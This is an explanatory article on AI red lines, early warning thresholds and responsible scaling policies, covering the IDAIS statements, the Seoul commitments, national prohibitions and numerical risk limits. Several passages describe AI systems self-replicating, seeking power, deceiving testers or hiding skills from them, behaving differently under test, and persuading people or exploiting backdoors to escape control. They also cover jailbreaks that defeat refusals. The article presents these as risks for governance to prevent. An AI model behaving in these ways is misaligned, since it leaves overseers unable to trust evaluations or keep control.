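# Red lines and early warning thresholds for frontier AI, and their relation to responsible scaling policies

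## Where the proposal comes from and the terms it uses

In AI governance, a red line is a capability, behaviour or use of AI that developers and governments should prevent, whatever its benefits. An early warning threshold is a measurable level of capability, lower than the red line, which shows that a model may cross the line or come close to it. In 2024, an international group of scientists combined the two ideas in a proposal to prohibit a short list of outcomes and begin stricter checks on a model before it can bring any of them about. Several AI companies had by then published policies that tie safeguards to what their models can do, and the scientists presented their proposal as a way to make those policies consistent with one another.

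A lower threshold is meant to give warning before a model gains a forbidden ability. Suppose a government forbids AI models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If nobody tests for that ability until training ends, the forbidden model already exists when the test finds it. Thieves may copy its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and if the developer has published them, nobody can recall the copies. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a UK government guide for companies published just before the first AI Safety Summit, notes that a high-risk system can do harm through a leak or theft even if its developer never releases it. It advises companies to guard against "overshooting" with "intentionally lower buffer thresholds". These are early warning thresholds under another name, since they trigger safeguards before a model reaches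 the level of real concern.

The guide and the scientists' proposal both concern frontier AI, which the UK government defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer meets it, even though its capabilities have not changed.

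Testers use capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These evaluations test whether the model can do something dangerous, or a simpler task that stands in for it. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, further training or more computation. Testers therefore can't tell from a poor score alone whether the model is weak or they elicited too little of its ability. When the concern is misuse by people, testers often measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of success above what it would be without the model. Uplift is relative to a baseline, such as the same person with an internet connection, so two studies with different baselines can report different uplift for the same model.

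A responsible scaling policy is a company's published commitment to tie safeguards to its models' capabilities. Some companies call theirs a preparedness framework or a frontier safety framework. The core of the policy is an if-then commitment, such as "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place, or stop". The British guide calls the practice responsible capability scaling. A company names its thresholds in advance, attaches specific safeguards to each, and prepares to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The guide calls for thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. It also acknowledges that evaluation science is so young that no fixed set of tests is likely to detect every identified risk reliably.

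### The Beijing and Venice statements

The scientists' proposal came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. He credits those conferences with contributing to several arms control treaties. Gardels is not a neutral observer, since he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting.

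The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories listed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do, and described the list as non-exhaustive:

- copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
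- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The line on deception protects the rest, because a model that can mislead its testers spoils the evidence on which every other judgement depends.

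The signatories looked to governments to enforce the red lines. Each government would register models and training runs above certain levels of computation or capability. An international audit would judge whether each country's rules met a common standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. The signatories also wanted methods for testing the lines to be ready before any model came close to crossing one. They named some candidates, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and automated evaluation, but left it to later work to set the levels at which anyone should act.

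Participants took up that work at the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, which focused on how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a press release from the research organisation FAR.AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they described early warning thresholds as levels of capability "indicating that a model may cross or come close to crossing" a red line. This covers both a model that is still short of the line and one that may have already crossed it undetected because the test was too coarse. The safety margin, the distance between the threshold and the red line, therefore has to allow for both growth in capability and measurement error. In July 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had similarly suggested yellow lines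 as warnings alongside red ones, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China.

Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and Geoffrey Hinton signed both statements, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement, as did Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland. The statements are proposals by scientists and other experts. No state is a party to them, and neither contains a commitment by a company.

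The statements may still have had some influence. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU classes the Beijing statement as a "Track 2" initiative, meaning unofficial talks held alongside government ones, and reports that such texts have informed official negotiations. Zhang went further in the Venice press release, claiming that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies. He co-founded the dialogues, and he named no rule or law that resulted.

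### How the Venice design would work

States would first require regular tests of every frontier developer's models for concerning capabilities, and third parties would audit each developer before deployment, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to verify its claims. If a model's capabilities fall below the early warning thresholds, IDAIS considers "limited testing and evaluation" sufficient. The quality of even these limited tests matters a lot, because a model that scores too low due to weak elicitation never reaches the stricter stages.

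Once a model exceeds a threshold, its developer has to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The signatories asked for more than further tests because testing can alert people to risks but yields only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot support a guarantee. They borrowed the safety case from other branches of safety-critical engineering and asked for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the company itself, including staff incentives and who is accountable for what. Gardels printed a different wording, in which the developer has to show a low probability of harm in a transparent and explainable manner. Neither version gives a figure, so a regulator would have to decide how low is low enough,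 or how much of the scientific community has to be convinced.

States "could" then require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. This wording is weaker than that for tests and audits, which states "should" mandate, even though expert approval is the step that most clearly lets someone outside the company hold a model back. The timing is also unclear. In their opening summary, the signatories ask for a safety case before deployment, and they add further training only in the passage on expert approval. The difference is large for a red line such as self-replication, because the danger can arise inside the company before any release.

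The signatories suggested monitoring AI systems after release because they expected the systems to interact with one another and with users in ways that no earlier test would reveal. The monitoring would include continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, a central database of incidents, and reports on where AI enters critical systems. Automated checks would also run alongside the model, test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and shut the model down safely if someone operates it outside the conditions the case covers.

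As an invented example of how the stages fit together, suppose regulators applying the Beijing line on weapons set the early warning threshold where a model matches specialists at working out why a virology experiment has failed. A model that falls well short after serious elicitation can be released with the ordinary tests and audit. Reaching the threshold does not in itself mean that a model has crossed the red line, because good laboratory advice is still some way from a weapon. But the developer then has to argue, with evidence, that the model will not give anyone substantial help towards a weapon, and may have to persuade outside experts of this before training it further.

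The signatories did not settle who sets the thresholds or how far below the line each should lie. They wrote that "we should set" them, and acknowledged that the red lines still needed more scientific consensus. They sketched an international body that would ensure states adopt at least model registration, disclosure, and tripwires, which are conditions agreed in advance that trigger a response. In time, the same body could enforce each country's version of the scheme through verification (checks by outsiders that a claim about a model or a safeguard is true). National versions might differ, but states should work towards recognising one another's.

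The signatories wrote that the whole approach "builds on and harmonizes the existing patchwork of voluntary commitments", and gave responsible scaling policies as their example. It builds on these policies in that both set a level of capability at which a duty begins. Harmonising them is harder, because under a responsible scaling policy the company normally chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and two companies may choose differently. The Venice text has no procedure for turning such thresholds into a shared one, so it would be fairer to read "harmonizes" as an aim.

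### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, four months before Venice, sixteen companies made promises on much the same subject at a summit in Seoul. The companies, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, monitor how close it was to doing so, and explain how they had set the thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

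The thresholds in the Seoul commitments are mainly risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept and take its safeguards into account. An early warning threshold is set lower and depends only on a model's capabilities; safeguards are considered only in the safety case. The Seoul text's closest equivalent to an early warning is a promise to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold, but the companies did not say what they would do when a model came close. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies could both keep the commitments with thresholds that nobody could compare. Outside scrutiny was also optional, since the companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing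 their risks.

On 22 May ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which committed them to agreeing on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. Their examples were models that help non-state actors towards chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's digital secretary, said in Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* that companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial session but did not join the agreement. However, the Chinese company Zhipu had signed the companies' text the day before, and Chinese scientists had taken part in the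 scientists' dialogues.

*AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CFG, urged the countries that had signed in Seoul to agree on concrete action at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In that summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, participants praised the earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which adds nothing to the commitments.

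### What the later dialogues changed

In Shanghai in July 2025, the IDAIS scientists focused on deception by AI systems. They asked for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and what the organisers' page calls "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These red lines cover actions that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing list covers what a system is able to do. An early warning threshold is harder to set for a forbidden action than for an ability. An ability usually grows gradually, so tests can track it, but a model that is able to deceive its overseers may do so rarely, or only when it detects no test. Concordia AI observed that earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future, while the Shanghai signatories held that some existing systems already show both the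 capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' control.

The London meeting of April 2026 returned to capability thresholds and sought stronger legal backing for them. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in English. The statement covers cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. For cyberattacks, the signatories want thresholds that trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delay in release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delay would give defenders time to repair weaknesses, and the signatories thought it most important for models with openly published weights, because nobody can undo their release. For biological misuse, they propose tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for public authorities, so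 that developers do not make the most important judgements alone.

Under the Venice proposal, crossing a threshold obliged the developer to produce a safety case, whereas in the London cyber proposal it triggers tests and provides more time. The signatories had reason to want time, since they expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. They also said that governments and developers should jointly set the thresholds, at least for cyber capabilities, which Venice had left undecided.

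## What counts as a red line

People use the term "red line" for four kinds of prohibition, although the Beijing signatories put all five of their red lines on one list. A forbidden use is something people may not do with an AI system. A forbidden behaviour is something the system itself may not do, whoever asks. A forbidden capability is something the system must not even be able to do. An intolerable outcome is a harm that must not happen by any route. To prevent a biological attack, for instance, a government could forbid people to plan one with a chatbot, require developers to make the chatbot refuse to help, forbid them to build a chatbot that can help, or hold them liable if an attack takes place with its help.

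A government would enforce these rules at different times. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) sorts national prohibitions into capabilities, uses and outcomes, and matches each with a way of enforcing it. Regulators can test for a capability before a model's release. They have to police what people do to enforce a ban on a use, and they depend on incident reports and liability after the harm to enforce a ban on an outcome. The scheme has no separate category for a model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. A developer can test this before release, but cannot try every request that users will later think of.

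Surveillance shows how a ban on a use differs from a rule on behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, covers both. Under a ban on the use, a city may not run AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if its software can do it. Under a rule on behaviour, an AI agent that looks after a home's security must not track the neighbours' movements, even if the owner tells it to. The developer has to build in this limit and make it hold against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. But a model that refuses to help still has the knowledge it refuses to share, and someone who steals its weights can try to train the refusals away. A ban on the capability would avoid this problem because the model would not have the knowledge.

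### Hard cases for the Beijing list

Three of the five IDAIS Beijing red lines, those on replication, cyberattack and deception, prohibit capabilities, which they describe as things no system should "be able to" do. The line on power seeking prohibits conduct, saying that no system should "take actions" to increase its power unduly. The line on weapons prohibits an effect on other people, namely an increase in their ability to design such weapons. A system that could seize power but never tries to therefore complies with the line on power, whereas a system that could copy itself unaided breaks the line on replication even if it never does so.

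A coding agent might write some of the software a company uses to train its next model. The signatories counted the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as self-improvement, so the red line covers building a more capable successor. But they prohibited this only "without explicit human approval and assistance", and here engineers assign and review the work, so the agent does not cross the line by doing it. An agent that could run the whole project alone would cross the line even if the engineers never let it, because the ability itself is forbidden.

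"Approval and assistance" is also ambiguous. Suppose a manager approves an automated training run and nobody helps with it. If the signatories meant to require both approval and assistance, the system crosses the red line. If they meant to rule out only runs that have neither, a company could comply just by having a manager approve each run.

The line cannot be about the model alone, because whether a system can act without approval also depends on its passwords, budget and access to computers. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed session in London. According to *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, an account of the session by the think tank The Future Society, they considered denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud services. They also recognized that this could fail, because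 a capable model might find a backdoor or persuade people to act for it.

The cyber line has a different problem, which is that it can cover tools used for defence. Security firms test their clients' defences by breaking into their systems, so an AI tool for this work has to be able to attack. IDAIS drew the line at systems able to carry out attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Because the line depends on what a system is able to do, the tool crosses it as soon as it could do that much damage unaided, even if the firm only uses it on consenting clients. The signatories could have prohibited the losses instead, which would allow the tool, but nobody would breach the line until the damage was done.

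"Unduly" has to exclude some gains in power, because almost any useful agent makes some. An agent gains resources when it books more computing time to finish a calculation or persuades a colleague to share a file. The OECD blog post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* acknowledges that such benign cases are difficult to tell from malicious ones. It suggests either replacing "unduly" with a test of whether an action gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", or adding a list of special cases. The suggested test is easier to apply, but it no longer depends on whether anyone authorised the gain, so an agent that installs a powerful new program on its owner's orders would cross the red line.

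The word "substantially" in the line on weapons excludes the small help that any chemistry course gives, but it leaves open how much help is too much and for whom. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of designing a working weapon from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and a trained specialist's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance has grown a hundredfold but by only about 0.01 percentage points, while the specialist's has grown by half, or ten percentage points. A regulator who measures ratios would worry about the novice, and one who measures differences would worry about the specialist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about "meaningful uplift", a phrase common in thresholds for biological weapons. It argues that the phrase identifies the right concern but cannot be enforced consistently without numbers.

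The IDAIS red line on deception is hardest to apply to research. The word "consistently" excludes occasional false answers. But if scientists train a model to hide a skill from a regulator's testers, to find out whether the testers will notice, and they repeatedly fail to, the model has the forbidden ability. IDAIS made no exception for such experiments, although they are one of the few ways to learn how to enforce the line. Successful deception leaves testers no sign of it, so outside an experiment they find this ability only when the deception fails.

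### The Global Call's uses and behaviours

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao from the scientists' dialogues. The organisers define red lines as specific, internationally agreed bans on those uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous ever to allow. They don't endorse any specific line, but they give examples under both headings. Their examples of forbidden uses are:

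- handing decisions on launching nuclear weapons to AI;
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- passing off an AI system as a human;
- generating sexual images of children, or drawing children into hidden or manipulative interactions;
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts.

The red-line behaviours are cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and continued operation when people have lost control of the system and cannot shut it down.

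The organisers describe behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which would make them capabilities. In the OECD blog post supporting the same campaign, behaviours are actions that a system must never take. Two people could therefore both support a red line on a "behaviour" while one wants developers to remove an ability and the other wants them to make the system refuse.

The examples also apply at different stages of a model's development and release. For cyberattack, the organisers would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, so a security firm could keep such an agent if it controlled access. For weapons they would prohibit deployment, and for self-replication both development and deployment. Under these examples, a company could keep a model that can help with weapons inside its own laboratory, but not one that can replicate itself.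 One of the cyber examples covers finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than anyone can patch them. This depends on the defenders as well as the model, so a system that crosses the line one year might not cross it the next if defenders get faster at patching.

After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six domains came up each time: uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Participants in the London session, which the organisers count among these workshops, covered all six and added autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice (including political surveillance and sentencing by AI). The Future Society notes that the lines discussed in London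 had notable support but not full consensus. Because the same organisers convened the workshops, the agreement on six domains, which the campaign presents as independent, is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The Venice scientists had a narrower concern. Their early warning thresholds are levels of capability, so they work only where a system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, as with weapons assistance, cyberattack and self-replication. Many uses don't follow this pattern. Software that recognises faces well enough for mass surveillance already exists, so a government would learn nothing about the danger of misuse by testing it again. Warnings would have to come from elsewhere, such as contracts for cameras or complaints from the public. The Future Society suggests that incidents can act as early warnings, which could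 cover uses and outcomes as well as capabilities. But incidents give less notice than tests, because they happen when someone is already using the system.

### What national rules prohibit

National governments have so far mostly prohibited uses of AI, rather than capabilities or outcomes. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among them the EU, the UK, India, Brazil, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. They read the original texts of laws, bills, guidance and strategies published up to 30 July 2026 and recorded 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Ninety concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates.

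These governments least often cover the dangers on the Beijing list. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on CBRN weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. None of the 127 prohibitions defines the capability level at which it takes effect. The approaches to loss of control have little in common. Under Emirati ethics guidance, AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans, while an assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a way to shut systems down in real time. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and developers under the EU's code of practice commit not to proceed.

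Stricter prohibitions are not better enforced either. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. Schwab and colleagues explain that most of these are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, whose drafters relied on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputations. Conditional prohibitions more often belong to a regulatory system that already has a supervisor.

The researchers usually made one record for each section of a text, so a government that divides its law into more sections can appear to prohibit more. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan together account for more than half of the prohibitions on uses. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where a state might keep its rules on weapons, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models. A state without a frontier developer has little control over what developers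 build, and criminal law and online safety law gave legislators ready-made ways to regulate uses. The figures therefore don't show that governments considered and rejected capability lines, but they do support the researchers' conclusion that negotiators of an international agreement would find little national practice to copy for the most severe risks.

### The argument for absolute prohibitions

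Most technology regulation weighs harm against benefit. Supporters of red lines want some things prohibited whatever their benefits, and they take their precedents from arms control. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, whose drafters treated certain risks as intolerable in themselves rather than as something to manage. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the same treaties as evidence that rival states can agree on prohibitions. They note that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

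Applied to an AI capability, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some outcomes are unacceptable whatever the benefit.
2. People can describe these outcomes in advance.
3. Barring the capability prevents the outcome.
4. Developers and governments can see the capability approaching in time to stop.

Most people would agree that some outcomes, such as a pandemic that kills millions, are unacceptable whatever the benefit. But governments regulate risks, and a risk is only a chance of the outcome. Every microbiology course slightly increases the chance that someone will start a pandemic. If no benefit could justify any such increase, universities would have to stop teaching the subject. A ban can also cause deaths by delaying a treatment that would have saved lives.

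Supporters can reply that they want to rule out only a chance of harm above some level. The OECD blog post compares AI with nuclear power, where operators must show an extraordinarily low probability of failure before they may run a plant. A regulator can then refuse every plant that misses the standard, whatever the electricity would be worth. This kind of absolute rule is workable, but somebody first has to choose the probability, and a sensible choice has to consider what society gives up. Losing a treatment also differs from losing control over AI, because researchers can still develop the treatment later. The premise is therefore strongest for irreversible harms. It is weak for the "serious financial losses" in the Beijing cyber line, since societies already accept a risk of such losses from banks.

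There are good arguments both for and against the idea that people can describe the outcomes in advance. Engineers who calculate the risk of a reactor accident start from a list of ways the reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment, where new kinds of failure keep appearing. But a government can forbid an outcome, such as any AI-assisted release of a pathogen, without knowing every way it could happen. IDAIS also called its own list of red lines non-exhaustive so that later meetings could add to it.

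The missing routes make it hard to design a test, because a tester must know what to look for. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes that regulators make definitions precise enough to test by marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. This should work for replication, because a copy either exists or does not, but regulators may never run out of unclear cases of "undue" influence.

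The third premise, that barring a capability prevents the outcome, is the easiest to dispute. Many dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad purposes. For example, the skill needed to find a hole in a bank's software also helps the bank close it. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also requires an attacker with a motive and a target with poor defences. A ban on the capability also takes it away from defenders, and it may not stop attackers, who can turn to a model from a country that did not join the ban.

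The chemical and biological weapons conventions are a weaker precedent for banning an AI capability than they seem. They permit toxic chemicals and dangerous microbes in types and quantities that suit peaceful purposes, such as medicine. A ban on an AI capability regardless of its purpose would go further. The rules for dual-use research in the life sciences are a closer match, and Jackson and colleagues consider them the most technically mature attempt to govern capabilities that could enable mass harm. But those rules mainly require dangerous experiments to be reviewed and do not generally ban them.

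Supporters still have a strong practical reason to act on capabilities. Attackers are many and unknown, but only a few companies build frontier models, and a regulator can test those models before release. Punishing misuse afterwards would be too late to prevent a pandemic. This supports barring a capability when a single use could do irreversible damage and defenders gain little from having it too. Helping to build a biological weapon fits that description much better than finding software flaws.

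One way to keep the benefits is to forbid the behaviour but not the capability, so that a model can still help with vaccines but refuses to help with weapons. According to the OECD blog post, developers would have to show that the refusals hold against essentially every prompt, including those designed to defeat them, and with current language models they "probably" cannot. If regulators put the burden of proof on developers, as the Beijing signatories wanted, a strict rule on behaviour might keep today's models off the market just as a ban on the capability would.

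It is unclear whether anyone would foresee the capability. Jackson and colleagues point out that improvements in the underlying technology can change the risks suddenly. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In London, experts objected that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary, because self-improvement is continuous and companies already use AI to train AI.

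Arbitrariness is the least serious of these worries. A speed limit is arbitrary in the same sense, and drivers can still obey it. A continuous rise in ability even helps, because testers can follow the trend. Sudden jumps and concealed abilities are worse, since a precise limit doesn't help a regulator who cannot measure the ability correctly. Supporters can partly address both problems by setting a threshold well below the red line, but the more the tests miss, the lower the threshold has to be, and the more harmless models it will catch.

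### Researchers' views on a line for automated research

All four premises are harder to maintain for automated AI research, because the feared outcome, an intelligence explosion, is a process whose early stages are ordinary engineering. In this hypothetical process, AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same in turn, faster each time. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about a red line for automated AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

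Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided on whether a red line would be a good response. Field and colleagues call the participants "split" in their abstract but describe stronger scepticism towards red lines in their conclusion. Almost all participants favoured more transparency. Some also heard the Beijing wording on self-improvement and assessed it as the basis for a treaty.

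Opinion on the danger itself differed by employer. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and most of those who felt little concern were academics. But all the remarks on red lines that Field and colleagues attribute to a numbered participant come from nonprofit staff and current or former employees of frontier companies, rather than academics. Several of these participants doubted that red lines were the right remedy even though they took the danger seriously.

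They mainly objected that a red line becomes less relevant as it becomes easier to test. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Suppose a government forbids models that score above 90% on a test of machine-learning engineering. Anyone can check the score, but a model might exceed 90% while people still choose every experiment, in which case no intelligence explosion is near. Another model might score below 90% and still speed up research in ways the test does not measure. The government could instead forbid "autonomous self-improvement", which is what people fear, but inspectors would then have to decide whether a program that makes other programs run faster counts.

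Other objections concerned enforcement and timing. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. One former employee of a frontier company said that a line could hold back beneficial work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. Another compared red lines to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The comparison is partly favourable, because everyone can see whether a crude rule has been followed. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, for example through mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Reporting would not oblige a company to stop, but it would help outsiders, because half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models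 for internal use.

The study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold them. The participants were not a random sample, and only about one in seven of those invited took part. A single researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions into categories. Field and colleagues told participants that a red line is a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments. This definition is broader than a ban and would include an early warning threshold in the Venice sense. A participant who rejected a fixed prohibition on self-improvement might have accepted a limit that only triggered closer examination. The objection about concrete lines is also much weaker against such a limit, since a poorly chosen test would lead to an unnecessary review rather than force the developer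 to give up the model.

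## Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Limits on AI can apply to training compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability in the trained model, such as being able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that a society or company will accept, such as an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Only the risk threshold is defined directly in terms of harm. Capability serves as a proxy for risk because more capable models can usually do more damage, and compute serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable.

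Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use each type of threshold for a different purpose. The compute threshold identifies models that deserve closer scrutiny, since a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Testers then check whether those models reach a capability threshold, and any model that does needs further safeguards. The risk threshold sets how much risk is tolerable, and therefore where the capability threshold should lie and how strong the safeguards should be. For example, a model might pass the compute threshold but show little knowledge of biology in testing, in which case it would need no safeguards against biological misuse.

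### The argument for starting from risk

When Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, three frontier companies had published capability thresholds, but none seemed to have a clear limit on the harm it would accept. The companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also lead a company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately to accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference.

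Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first choose a risk threshold and then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. The regulator or company can then estimate the capability level at which the risk would become intolerable without safeguards, and set the capability threshold there. A company could also compare its risk estimate directly with the risk threshold before each release, as companies in other industries do. In both cases, Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release would not automatically stop.

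One objection to risk thresholds is that companies would produce artificially low risk estimates, since the uncertainty is large enough to support almost any figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one stage of an attack. A second objection is that choosing a tolerable number of deaths requires value judgements on which people will never agree. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. They would prefer regulators to make the judgements, because the harm would fall mainly on people outside the company.

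Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds partly because a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Under the compromise, the limit only informs the decision, so it gives weaker protection. They accept, for example, that a company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings substantial benefits. A company under commercial pressure could easily persuade itself that either condition holds.

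### Risk limits in other industries

Aviation and nuclear power have used numerical risk limits for decades. Under American guidance from 1988, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

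*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that American nuclear operators must show a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The French limit for reactor failure is 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the American limit for core damage. In both countries the government sets the limit and the operator has to prove that it meets it, whereas under most responsible scaling policies the AI company does both.

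These limits also reflect choices that no measurement can settle. Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear rule is especially strict about large accidents, and requires an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

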